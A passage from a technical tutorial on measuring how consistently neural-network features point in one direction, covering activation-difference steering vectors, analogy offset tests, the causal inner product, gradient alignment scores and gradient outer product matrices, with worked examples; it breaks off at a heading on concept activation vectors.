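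Besides the average, a useful report gives the number of inputs, how many had no direction, the spread of the lengths, the two largest eigenvalues of $M$, and a histogram of the pairwise cosines. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* also recommends examining this histogram rather than the mean alone. If the inputs fall into known groups, such as handwritten digits and hand gestures that show the same number, the report should also give the mean cosine within each group and between groups. For two groups of equal size, the overall mean is roughly midway between the average within-group value and the between-group value. Splitting case (b) by group gives a mean cosine of 1 within groups and 0 between them. Both values are 0.5 in case (c) for any split made without looking at the directions.

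## Scores from differences between activations

To score a feature from activation differences, a researcher collects pairs of inputs that differ in one property, such as English sentences and their French translations. The researcher runs the network on both inputs in each pair, records the activations at one layer and one token position, and subtracts them, always in the same order. Any of the formulas above then measures how well the differences agree. The main difficulty is choosing the pairs, because the score reflects anything that changes consistently across them, whether intended or not.

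### Word offsets and shuffled pairs

The procedure began with word vectors, where each word has one fixed vector and there is no layer to choose. Mikolov and colleagues tested it in 2013 by moving an offset from one pair of words to another. For example, they subtracted the vector for France from the vector for Paris, added the result to the vector for China, and looked up the nearest word. The test was passed if that word was Beijing.

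Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, showed that a pass is weak evidence. Write the pairs as $(a, a^*)$ and $(b, b^*)$, with offsets $o_a = a^*-a$ and $o_b = b^*-b$. Apart from the vectors' lengths, the test looks for the word $b^*$ that makes this product largest:

$$(b+o_a)\cdot b^* = b\cdot b^* + o_a\cdot o_b + o_a\cdot b.$$

Only the middle term compares the offsets. The first term measures how similar China and Beijing are, and it was the largest of the three in the vectors Fournier and colleagues examined. Beijing can therefore score highest just because its vector lies close to China's. The usual test also excludes the three given words as answers. When those words were allowed, accuracy on inflections such as "album" and "albums" fell from 69% to 10%.

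Fournier and colleagues proposed two replacements. The offset concentration score is the mean pairwise cosine of the offsets. The pairing consistency score compares these cosines with those obtained after shuffling the second words among the pairs, so that France may end up with Beijing. It is the probability that a cosine from the true pairs exceeds one from the shuffled pairs, averaged over 50 shuffles, so 0.5 means no difference.

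They applied both to a set of 40 relations with up to 50 word pairs each. The table gives the results for word2vec, a standard set of word vectors. In the "mismatched" column, the second words come from a different relation, so a singular noun might be paired with a past-tense verb.

| Type of relation | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled | Concentration, mismatched | Pairing consistency |
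|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (album, albums) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.147 | 0.851 |
| Derivation (begin, beginner) | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.120 | 0.679 |
| Facts (Austria, Vienna) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.260 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning (synonyms, antonyms) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.093 | 0.539 |

Shuffled pairs score above zero because countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another, so every offset from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction. For factual relations, this accounts for nearly all of the agreement, and shuffled pairs agree even more than true ones. Pairs of words picked at random scored 0.000, and with that as the baseline, every row of the table except perhaps the last would look like evidence for a relation.

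Shuffling doesn't change the average offset, which is the average of the second words minus the average of the first, however one pairs them. It changes the lengths of the individual offsets. Writing $v_i$ for the offsets, the expansion used earlier for $R$ gives

$$\sum_{i\neq j} v_i\cdot v_j = \Big|\sum_i v_i\Big|^2 - \sum_i |v_i|^2.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every pairing, so the dot products are larger on average when the offsets are shorter. Suppose two inputs without a property lie at 0 and 10 on a number line, and two with it lie at 1 and 11. Pairing neighbours gives offsets of +1 and +1, with a cosine of 1. The other pairing gives +11 and −9, with a cosine of −1. The average offset is +1 in both cases. This fits Fournier and colleagues' observation that relations whose paired words were more similar also had higher pairing consistency.

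The appropriate baseline depends on the claim. For a vector that moves text from English to French, it may be enough that the two languages occupy different regions. The claim that a direction encodes "capital of" is stronger, because adding that direction to France should lead to Paris rather than another capital, and only the shuffled comparison tests this.

### Counterfactual word pairs in a language model

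Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, applied the offset test to LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used the token vectors in its final matrix, written $u$ in the first section and $\gamma$ here to avoid confusion with unit vectors. These are weights, not activations, so the test needs no prompts, but the subtraction and scoring work the same way. They define a concept such as male⇒female as having a direction if $\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})$ and all similar differences are positive multiples of one vector, which is the condition $R = 1$.

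Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts. Twenty-two came from the word-pair collection that Fournier and colleagues used, four were translations between languages, and one contrasted common words with rarer synonyms. The number of pairs per concept ranged from 4 (such as "he" and "his") to 63 (such as "album" and "albums"). They used only words that form a single token, which excluded "princess" because the model splits it into "prin" and "cess". They could not fix the problem that some tokens, such as the French word "est" (east), are also pieces of unrelated words like "estuary" and "estrogen", so one vector represents several meanings. They say this added a lot of noise.

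They held out each pair in turn, averaged the differences of all the other pairs, scaled the average to unit length, and projected the held-out pair's difference onto it. They then compared these projections with those of 100,000 random word pairs. They report that the held-out differences lay substantially further along the estimated direction than the random ones for every concept except thing⇒part (bus, seats).

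Each held-out difference keeps its length, so the projections are not cosines, and a long difference can project further than a short one that is better aligned with the direction. The comparison also uses random pairs, the lenient baseline that gave 0.000 for word2vec. The result is good evidence that a concept shifts token vectors in a common direction, but it does not show whether the country⇒capital direction leads from Austria to Vienna or only towards capitals in general.

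### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues did not use the ordinary dot product for these projections. A language model's predictions depend on the final activation $h$ and the token vectors only through the products $h\cdot\gamma$. For any invertible matrix $A$, one can replace every $\gamma$ by $A\gamma$ and every $h$ by $A^{-\top}h$, and since

$$(A^{-\top}h)\cdot(A\gamma) = h\cdot\gamma,$$

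the model predicts exactly the same words. The cosine between two differences, however, generally changes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* generalises the point: versions of the hypothesis differ in which representations they treat as the same. Anyone who treats these two models as the same needs a score that doesn't depend on $A$.

To find one, Park and colleagues required that concepts which can vary freely of each other be perpendicular. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They also assumed that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, the readings of two such concepts are uncorrelated. Knowing that a word is French says little about whether it refers to a man. These conditions determine the inner product up to one free positive number per dimension. Park and colleagues set all of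 these to 1, a choice for which they say they have no principle, and obtained the causal inner product

$$\langle v, w\rangle_C = v^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, w,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors over the whole vocabulary. It has the required invariance. A change of coordinates turns the covariance into $A\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)A^\top$, and

$$(Av)^\top\big(A\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)A^\top\big)^{-1}(Aw) = v^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}w.$$

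Using the causal inner product can change a score substantially. Suppose the vocabulary has a variance of 100 along the first axis, a variance of 1 along the second, and no correlation between them. The differences $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have an ordinary cosine of 0.98, but their causal inner product is $100/100 - 1/1 = 0$, so by this measure they are perpendicular. Ten units along the first axis count the same as one unit along the second, because each is one standard deviation. Rescaling the space once and then using ordinary cosines gives the same scores. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach and places tokens and contexts in one shared space.

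In LLaMA-2, the choice between ordinary and causal cosines mattered less than the argument implies. Ordinary cosines between most unrelated concepts were already near zero, which surprised Park and colleagues. The causal version did remove some overlaps, notably between word frequency and many other concepts. In Gemma-2B, another language model, only the causal cosines captured the concepts' meanings.

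*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, argues that the perpendicular arrangements reported for categories and hierarchies of concepts appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. Near-zero cosines are easy to obtain, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. This objection doesn't apply to the held-out projections, because they had to exceed what random pairs produce.

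This inner product, mentioned in the first section, connects the direction for reading a concept with the direction for changing it. If $\bar\gamma$ is the average difference for male⇒female, then $\bar\gamma\cdot h$ reads the concept from the final activation $h$, and the vector to add to $h$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma$. Adding it after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and left the choice between "King" and "king" nearly unchanged. This result does not cover the middle layers, where the scores use ordinary cosines.

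### Directional agreement and direction consistency

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and the longer thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compute differences inside a chat model, Llama 2 7B Chat. Their 36 datasets each concern one behaviour, such as preferring ten dollars now to a hundred dollars in a week. They feed each multiple-choice question to the model twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter. They read the activation at that letter in layer 13 of 32 and subtract. The average of 250 such differences is the steering vector $\bar v$. Directional agreement is the mean cosine between the differences and this vector:

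$$DA = \frac1n\sum_i \cos(v_i, \bar v).$$

Sonthalia and colleagues, who study image models, compare each difference with the average of the others instead. Their direction consistency is

$$DC = \frac1n\sum_i \cos\big(v_i, \bar v_{-i}\big), \qquad \bar v_{-i} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} v_j.$$

To compare two regimes, such as handwritten digits and hand gestures, Sonthalia and colleagues average the differences from one regime and compute the cosine between that average and each difference from the other. No difference contributes to the average it is compared with, so none has to be left out of the average.

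Take the three differences $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$:

- The other two average to $(2,0)$ for the first difference, which gives a cosine of 1.
- For $(1,1)$ the others average to $(2.5,-0.5)$, and the cosine is $2/(\sqrt2\,\sqrt{6.5}) = 0.555$.
- For $(3,-1)$ the others average to $(1.5, 0.5)$, and the cosine is $4/(\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{2.5}) = 0.8$.

Direction consistency is the mean, 0.785. The pairwise cosines are 0.707, 0.949 and 0.447, with a mean of 0.701. The steering vector is $(2,0)$, which gives a directional agreement of 0.885, and the resultant length is 0.895. The same three vectors have scores from 0.70 to 0.90, so a paper that reports "a mean cosine of 0.8" has to specify which vectors the cosines compare.

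Direction consistency exceeds the mean pairwise cosine here because averaging cancels some of the disagreement between the other vectors. The more vectors there are, the more cancels. If all differences have the same length and every pair has the same cosine $c$, then

$$DC = \frac{c}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(n-2)\,c}{n-1}}}.$$

With two pairs, this score equals $c$. If $c = 0.1$, it rises to 0.22 with 10 pairs and 0.30 with 100, approaching $\sqrt{c} = 0.32$, even though the feature is no more consistent. Directional agreement, like $R$, is instead too high in small samples. Only the mean pairwise cosine stays at $c$ for any number of pairs.

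### Pairs that differ in more than one property

Using paired inputs prevents some confusion between correlated features. Park and colleagues note that if French text were mostly about men, a probe trained to detect French could also learn to respond to maleness. Pairing each word with its translation removes that correlation, because both words have the same gender. But few pairs of inputs match as closely as "king" and "roi". Two handwritten digits also differ in slant and stroke width, and two prompts also differ in length and phrasing.

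How such extra differences affect the score depends on whether the pairs share them. Suppose each difference is

$$v_i = s + b + e_i,$$

where $s$ is the effect of the property, $b$ is a nuisance change common to all pairs, and $e_i$ is a nuisance particular to pair $i$. Suppose also that all these parts are perpendicular to one another and that every $e_i$ has the same length $|e|$. Then each pair of differences has the cosine

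$$\frac{|s|^2+|b|^2}{|s|^2+|b|^2+|e|^2}.$$

With $|s| = 1$, $|e| = 2$ and no shared nuisance, the cosine between two pairs' differences is 0.2. A shared nuisance $b$ of length 2 raises this score to 0.56, even though it makes the average difference a worse estimate of $s$. The cosine between $s$ and the expected average difference, $s+b$, falls from 1 to 0.45. This could happen if every French text were also longer than its English partner. Adding more pairs, leaving one out or shuffling them doesn't help, because every pair contains $b$, including the shuffled ones.

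**Answer letters.** In the multiple-choice datasets, the answer letter can distort both the steering vector and the score. If the answer that shows the behaviour were always B, every difference would include the change from "A" to "B". Suppose that change has length 3, the behaviour has length 1, and the two are perpendicular. All the differences would be identical, so directional agreement would be 1, but the steering vector would lie 72 degrees away from the behaviour. If B is the matching answer in only half the questions, the letter effects cancel in the average and the steering vector points exactly along the behaviour. Directional agreement drops to 0.32, because each single difference still contains its letter change. Balancing the letters can therefore lower the score even though it improves the vector. Averaging each difference where B matches with one where A matches before scoring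 would remove the letter effect from both the vector and the score.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites a finding by Tan and colleagues that models favour particular answer tokens even when the training data are balanced, which partly explains why steering fails on some inputs.

**Matched images.** Sonthalia and colleagues construct pairs of photographs, since photographs don't come in pairs. Within one regime, they take as many images of, say, a 2 as of a 3, and pair each 2 with a different 3 so that the total distance between paired embeddings (the activations at the end of an image model) is as small as possible. They assume that two images with close embeddings are alike in everything but the number, and acknowledge that the pairs are only approximate.

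The matching uses the same space as the score. As the expansion above shows, shorter differences with the same average have larger dot products, so choosing the closest pairs tends to raise the score whether or not they are true counterparts. In the number-line example, it changes the cosine from −1 to 1. The average difference stays the same, so matching cannot change the direction of the estimated vector, but it can make the differences look more consistent. Sonthalia and colleagues use random pairs from the pooled images, without matching, as their baseline. Shuffling the images within the two classes would show how much of the score comes from the matching.

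*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs each activation from the positive texts with its nearest neighbour among the negative ones, and several positive activations may share a neighbour. Sharing a neighbour can by itself make the differences point in similar directions. For example, if $p_1$, $p_2$ and $q$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the differences $p_1-q$ and $p_2-q$ have a cosine of 0.5, although the cosine between $p_1$ and $p_2$ is 0. A negative activation used many times also counts many times in the average, so this matching can change the estimated direction too.

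*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tries to remove nuisances after the subtraction. It projects the average difference onto a few directions chosen for the target concept, discarding directions along which other, "nuisance" classes of text vary more than the target does. The paper checks for contamination by planting an irrelevant topic in the data and measuring the cosine between the steering vector and the topic's direction. This test is more specific than an alignment score, which cannot distinguish the topic from the concept, but it requires knowing which nuisance to look for.

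A researcher can instead build the pairs in a different way and compare the resulting vectors. Braun and colleagues did this with seven types of prompt. Some end with an answer letter, as above. Others leave the answer blank, and one prompt in each pair tells the model to show the behaviour, or gives five worked examples of it, while the other prompt does the same for avoiding it. For the same questions, the steering vectors from different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise cannot explain this, because vectors from repeated samples of 200 or more questions, all with a single prompt type, had cosines above 0.99.

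## Scores from the gradients of a feature

Unlike a score from activation differences, a score from gradients needs no matched pairs. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a feature $f$ and the layer at which to measure its direction. This can be the layer that $f$ reads or any earlier one.
2. Run $n$ inputs through the network and keep the activation $h_i$ at that layer for each.
3. Backpropagate from the value of $f$ to $h_i$. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards through the network, and one pass gives every coordinate of the gradient $v_i = \nabla f(h_i)$.
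4. Discard the inputs with $v_i = 0$ and report how many there were.
5. Divide each remaining gradient by its length.
6. Compute the resultant length $R$ of these unit vectors and convert it to the mean pairwise cosine.

In a language model, attention (the part of a layer that moves information between token positions) makes a feature at one position depend on earlier positions as well as its own. The feature has a separate gradient for each of these positions, and the choice of position can change the score, so we have to choose the position in the same way for every input. The feature's own position is the natural choice.

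An autoencoder feature has the form $\max(0,\, e\cdot h+b)$, where $\max(0,t)$ is known as a ReLU. If one differentiates the whole formula, step 4 removes every input on which the feature is inactive, but if one differentiates only $e\cdot h+b$, every input stays in the sample. At earlier layers, the gradients on inactive inputs may point in very different directions from those on active inputs and lower the score.

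### Scores with similar names

Several papers use "gradient alignment" or a similar name for other measurements. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. Its "gradient alignment score" is the cosine between the gradient from distillation at a token position and an ideal gradient computed from how often each next token led to success. Like Jin and colleagues' squared cosine, it compares two gradients at one point.

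*Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (2021) comes closer, because it compares the gradients of one function on many images. The function is a classifier's training loss, and the "gradient-alignment metric" is

$$r = \frac{\|\bar v\|_1}{\frac1n\sum_i\|v_i\|_1},$$

where $\|v\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Despite its name, $r$ can be 1 when the gradients disagree. The paper's own example is $(0,0,1)$ and $(1,0,0)$, which are perpendicular. It concludes that perpendicular gradients are enough to give $r=1$, but $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are also perpendicular and have $r=0.5$. The exact condition is that no coordinate is positive in one gradient and negative in another, so $r$ measures agreement of signs, coordinate by coordinate.

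*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses the mean cosine over pairs, with one example from each of two datasets. Its gradients are those of a language model's answers with respect to its weights, but its correction for noise works for any unit vectors. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the average unit gradients of two groups, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the mean pairwise cosines within each group. By the identities given earlier, the mean cosine between the groups is $m_A\cdot m_B$, and for large groups $c_A \approx |m_A|^2$ and $c_B\approx|m_B|^2$. Therefore

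$$\frac{m_A\cdot m_B}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}} \approx \cos(m_A, m_B).$$

If the mean cosine between gradients is 0.25 within each group and 0.20 across the two groups, the corrected value is 0.80. The groups' average directions are therefore similar, although individual gradients are noisy. The correction assumes that all disagreement within a group is independent noise, so two groups that each contain the same even mixture of two perpendicular directions would get a corrected score of 1.

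The paper also measured a baseline for no alignment. For 280 pairs of datasets that shared neither task nor answer format, the values averaged −0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.008, so the paper treats anything within ±0.02 as zero. A score for a feature's gradients needs a similar baseline, for example from the gradients of unrelated features.

Other work measures how much a gradient changes without separating changes in direction from changes in length. *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model* (2025) studies models that predict brain responses. It scores their nonlinearity by how much the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives, varies between inputs. The sigmoid feature from the first section counts as nonlinear under this score because its gradients differ in length, even though they all point in the same direction.

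*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) instead follows one image as an algorithm changes it step by step to raise a unit's activation. The path is straight if the unit's gradient keeps the same direction. The angle the gradient turned at the start of the path predicted how interpretable people found the unit, but the straightness of the whole path did not (correlation 0.02). The paper calls the evidence "very preliminary".

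### Scores of 1 by construction

An active autoencoder feature always has the gradient $e$ at the layer it reads, as the first section noted, so it scores 1 on any choice of inputs, even if the autoencoder's weights are random. A linear probe also scores 1, with or without a sigmoid, as does an ordinary neuron $\max(0,\, w\cdot h+b)$ if one differentiates with respect to the layer just before it.

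A score of 1 at this layer therefore cannot show that a neuron tracks a single concept. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, also have one fixed gradient. *PURE* (2024) and *DUNE* (2026) try to separate the concepts by identifying which units in the previous layer made the neuron active on each input. For a neuron that computes $w\cdot h+b$, unit $j$ contributes $w_jh_j$, which depends on the activation $h_j$ as well as the weight $w_j$.

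Suppose $w=(1,1)$, and the neuron receives $(5,0)$ for a photograph of a cat and $(0,5)$ for a photograph of a car. The gradient is $(1,1)$ for both photographs, but the contributions are $(5,0)$ and $(0,5)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0. *DUNE* scales the contribution vectors to unit length and clusters them, on the assumption that different concepts reach the neuron through different units. *PURE* clusters the inputs that activate the neuron most.

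Some features do have a changing gradient at their own layer. *WAQS* (2026) trains a quadratic probe, which can be written as

$$f(h) = h^\top W h + w\cdot h + b, \qquad \nabla f(h) = 2Wh + w,$$

where $W$ is a symmetric matrix. For example, $f(h) = 4h_1 + h_2^2$ has the gradient $(4, 2h_2)$. Between $h_2=0$ and $h_2=0.1$ the gradient turns by about 3 degrees, but at $h_2=2$ and $h_2=-2$ the two gradients are perpendicular. A quadratic probe thus has a nearly constant direction as long as $2Wh$ is short compared with $w$.

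*WAQS* steers along this gradient and recomputes it at every token. *RAPTOR* (2026) prefers linear probes for steering because nonlinear ones do not naturally yield a single reusable concept vector. Gradient scores can measure how close a nonlinear probe comes to having one. If a nonlinear probe scores 0.99 over the inputs of interest, its average gradient describes its local behaviour there almost as well as the individual gradients do.

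### Going back to earlier layers

At an earlier layer the score depends on the computation in between. Suppose an autoencoder reads the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. Hidden unit $k$ of the MLP takes the input $p_k\cdot h+s_k$, applies a nonlinear function $\phi$, and adds that multiple of a vector $q_k$ to the output. Where the autoencoder feature is active, the chain rule gives its gradient with respect to the MLP's input $h$:

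$$\nabla f(h) = \sum_k \phi'(p_k\cdot h + s_k)\,(e\cdot q_k)\,p_k.$$

The vectors $p_k$ and the products $e\cdot q_k$ are fixed, so only the slopes $\phi'$ can change between inputs. If $\phi$ is a ReLU, each slope is 1 or 0, depending on whether the hidden unit is on, so the gradient can differ only between inputs that switch on different units. Many networks also add the MLP's input to its output. If the autoencoder takes that sum as input, the gradient gains a constant term $e$, which usually makes the directions more alike.

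Attention also makes the gradient depend on the input. An attention head multiplies the activations at several positions by a fixed matrix $V$ and takes a weighted sum of the results. If one treats a position's weight $a$ as constant when differentiating, the gradient of $e\cdot h+b$ through one head is $aV^\top e$, and only its length depends on the input. With several heads, the gradient is a sum of such terms, and its direction shifts as the heads' weights change. The weights also depend on the activations, so differentiating them adds further terms.

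A gradient score depends on both where the computation starts and where it ends. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) derives vectors from Jacobians and notes that two parts of a network that start at the same layer but end at different ones give different vectors in the same space. A report of a gradient score should therefore name both the layer at which the gradient was taken and the layer that the feature reads.

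Normalisation can also change the cosine between a feature's gradients on two inputs. Language models usually apply LayerNorm before an MLP, which rescales the activation $h$ to a standard size. Without its other steps, LayerNorm maps $h$ to $h/|h|$. Making $h$ longer then doesn't change the output, so backpropagation through LayerNorm removes the part of the gradient that points along $h$. Suppose the gradient after LayerNorm is $(1,1)$ on both inputs. If the activations are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the gradients before LayerNorm are $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so the cosine drops from 1 to 0. To avoid this, researchers sometimes freeze LayerNorm, treating the number it divides by as a constant.

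Freezing LayerNorm can make a large difference to the cosine between gradients. GELU-1L, a one-layer language model with 512 coordinates per activation, has an autoencoder feature that responds to the ending "'t". The cosine between its gradients on "The quick brown fox doesn't" and "The quick brown fox dont" is 0.96 with LayerNorm frozen and 0.82 without freezing. When the last word is "testing", to which the feature responds much less, the two values are 0.77 and 0.32.

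But freezing LayerNorm isn't always more accurate. One can check the gradients by using them to predict how a feature changes when parts of the model are switched off. For a GELU-1L feature that responds to "it is", the full gradients predicted these changes well, while the gradients with LayerNorm frozen failed completely. For another feature, which responds to "is" in religious and political text, freezing gave better predictions. A higher alignment score alone therefore doesn't justify freezing LayerNorm.

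*Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) finds that cosines between training gradients and weights tend to shrink as the number of dimensions grows. A lower gradient score in a wider layer may therefore partly reflect the layer's width, so scores from models of different sizes may not be directly comparable.

### A feature made of two ReLUs

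A small example shows how the sample affects the score once a ReLU lies between the feature and the chosen layer. Let

$$f(h) = \max(0,h_1) + \max(0,h_2).$$

This is a tiny MLP with two hidden units, one for each coordinate. Its gradient takes four values:

| Signs of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | Gradient | Unit vector |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | $(1,1)$ | $(0.707, 0.707)$ |
| Only $h_1$ positive | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ |
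| Only $h_2$ positive | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| Both negative | $(0,0)$ | none |

Take one input from each of the three quadrants where the feature is active. The cosines are 0.707, 0.707 and 0, so the mean pairwise cosine is 0.471. If many inputs are spread equally over the same three quadrants, a third of all pairs come from the same quadrant and have a cosine of 1. Another four ninths of the pairs have a cosine of 0.707, and the remaining two ninths have a cosine of 0. The mean is now

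$$\tfrac13\cdot 1 + \tfrac49\cdot 0.707 + \tfrac29\cdot 0 = 0.648.$$

The resultant length is 0.80 in both cases because the average unit vector is the same. The mean pairwise cosine differs because a sample with exactly one input per quadrant cannot contain a pair from the same quadrant. For three inputs drawn at random from the active quadrants, the expected mean pairwise cosine is 0.648.

If both coordinates are positive on every sampled input, the score is exactly 1. On that quadrant $f(h)=h_1+h_2$, so the feature acts along a single direction there. The score would still be 1 if the function were quite different in the other three quadrants. The metric $r$ from the adversarial reprogramming paper would be 1 for all three samples, because no gradient has a negative coordinate.

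If the inputs cover all four quadrants equally, a quarter of them have zero gradients and are excluded from the score. The score of 0.648 then covers only the three quarters of the inputs to which the feature responds.

### The gradient outer product matrix

The gradient outer product matrix, introduced earlier, shows which directions the gradients occupy:

$$G = \frac1n\sum_i v_iv_i^\top, \qquad a^\top G a = \frac1n\sum_i (v_i\cdot a)^2.$$

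For a unit vector $a$, the product $v_i\cdot a$ is the slope of the feature along $a$ at input $i$, so $a^\top Ga$ is the average squared slope. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) points out that the eigenvector of $G$ with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which small changes have the largest average effect by this measure. If an eigenvalue is zero, the feature has no slope along its eigenvector at any of the sampled inputs.

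The rank of $G$, its number of non-zero eigenvalues, is the number of dimensions that the gradients span. Tansley and colleagues give three equivalent definitions of a function of rank at most $r$, for functions that are continuously differentiable everywhere:

- Its gradient always lies in one fixed $r$-dimensional subspace.
- Its value does not change when $h$ moves perpendicular to that subspace.
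- It can be written as $f(h)=g(Ah)$, where $A$ is a matrix with $r$ rows.

Engineers and statisticians call that subspace the active subspace. When $r=1$, this is the theorem from the first section, where parallel gradients imply $f(h)=g(a\cdot h)$. A measured matrix of rank one is weaker evidence because it is computed from only the sampled inputs.

Tansley and colleagues use the two-ReLU function as an example. With inputs spread equally over all four quadrants, the matrix is

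$$G = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 3/4 along $(1,1)$ and 1/4 along $(1,-1)$, so the first direction accounts for 75% of the total. In the matrix $M$ of the unit vectors, it accounts for only 67%, because $M$ doesn't give extra weight to the longer gradient $(1,1)$.

Multiplying the second ReLU by 10 makes the gap much wider. The gradients in the active quadrants become $(1,10)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,10)$. The largest eigenvalue of $G$ now makes up 99% of the total, and its eigenvector lies within 3 degrees of the vertical axis. For $M$ the figure is still 67%. Both figures are correct, but they are useful for different questions. A researcher can nearly ignore $h_1$ when asking which changes move the feature most, but not when asking whether the direction holds on every input, because the gradient in the lower right quadrant is horizontal. $G$ and $M$ also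 differ on inputs where a sigmoid has flattened out, because the short gradients there hardly affect $G$ but count fully in $M$.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) changes the coordinates of a network's activations and removes directions that have no effect on the next layer, judging by the gradients between the two layers. The method is meant to describe the whole network more simply, with features that interact sparsely.

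*Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (Beaglehole, Súkeník et al., 2024) also takes gradients with respect to intermediate activations. For a network with several outputs, it adds up one matrix per output. It describes the neural feature ansatz, a conjecture that the gradient matrix is almost proportional to $W^\top W$ after training, where $W$ is the weight matrix applied to the layer's activations. If the conjecture were always true, one could find the important directions from the weights without running any inputs.

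Tansley and colleagues show that the relation between $W^\top W$ and $G$ doesn't always hold. They prove that, under certain conditions on training, $W^\top W$ matches $G$ raised to the power $1/L$ in networks with $L$ linear layers. In a network with five linear layers, the cosine between the two matrices (with their entries laid out as vectors) rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 afterwards. Cosines between such matrices are never negative, and this one was already high before training, so a large cosine alone is limited evidence that the matrices match.

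The two-ReLU function is their counterexample. Its weight matrix is the identity, so the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ are all equal. The eigenvalues of $G$ are in the ratio 3 to 1, and they stay unequal when raised to any positive power. The weights determine only the input to each ReLU, while $G$ also depends on how often both ReLUs are active at the same time.

### Recovering the directions from data

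Backpropagation gives exact gradients for a feature inside a network. A researcher who has only examples and labels must first fit a predictor and then differentiate it. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, prove that in one setting these gradients can be useful even before the predictor is accurate.

The inputs are random vectors of $d$ coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the labels follow a polynomial that depends on only a few directions. Kernel ridge regression, a standard method for learning nonlinear functions, fits the labels, and the gradient outer product matrix is computed from the fitted predictor. Accurate prediction needs about $d^{q}$ examples, where $q$ is the degree of the polynomial. Recovering the directions takes only about $d^{p+\delta}$ examples, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,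 if the polynomial's terms up to degree $p$ already involve all the directions and the directions are not concentrated too heavily on any single coordinate.

Suppose $d=100$ and the labels are $a\cdot x + (a\cdot x)^3$, where $a$ is spread over all the coordinates. Ignoring constants, accurate prediction takes about $100^3$, or a million, examples. With $\delta=0.5$, about $100^{1.5}$, or a thousand, examples are enough to find the direction, because the linear part contains $a$.

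The same result shows how the method can mislead. If the labels are $a\cdot x + (b\cdot x)^2$, with $b$ perpendicular to $a$, the linear part contains only $a$. With a thousand examples, the matrix would be close to rank one, and the target would seem to depend on a single direction. Finding $b$ takes more than $100^2$ examples. The theorem does not cover probes trained on a language model's activations, but the risk is similar because the gradients describe the fitted probe, which may have missed part of the concept.

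Even exact gradients leave something open. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, show that the gradient outer product matrix cannot identify how a network represents a function internally. They study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons that learn a linear function. Since $\max(0,t)-\max(0,-t)=t$, two neurons can compute $x_1$ exactly:

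$$x_1 = \max(0,x_1) - \max(0,-x_1).$$

Both neurons lie along the horizontal axis. Now let $u=(0.5, 0.866)$ and $v=(0.5,-0.866)$, which point 60 degrees above and below that axis. Because $u+v=(1,0)$, four neurons can compute the same function:

$$x_1 = \max(0,u\cdot x)-\max(0,-u\cdot x)+\max(0,v\cdot x)-\max(0,-v\cdot x).$$

In both networks, the output has gradient $(1,0)$ everywhere except on the lines where a ReLU switches, so the alignment score is 1 and $G$ is the same rank-one matrix. But no neuron in the second network lies along the direction that $G$ recovers. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that with four or more neurons, every neuron can lie at any chosen angle between 0 and 90 degrees from that direction, on one side or the other, while the network still computes the function exactly.

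They also prove that ordinary training from small initial weights brings all the neurons close to the function's direction. In one run with 1,000 neurons and two input coordinates, the largest angle fell below 3 degrees before the network had fitted the data. The second network above is therefore possible, but this kind of training doesn't produce it. Differentiating each hidden neuron separately would tell the two networks apart, whereas the gradient of the output gives only the neurons' combined effect.

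### Concept activation vectors

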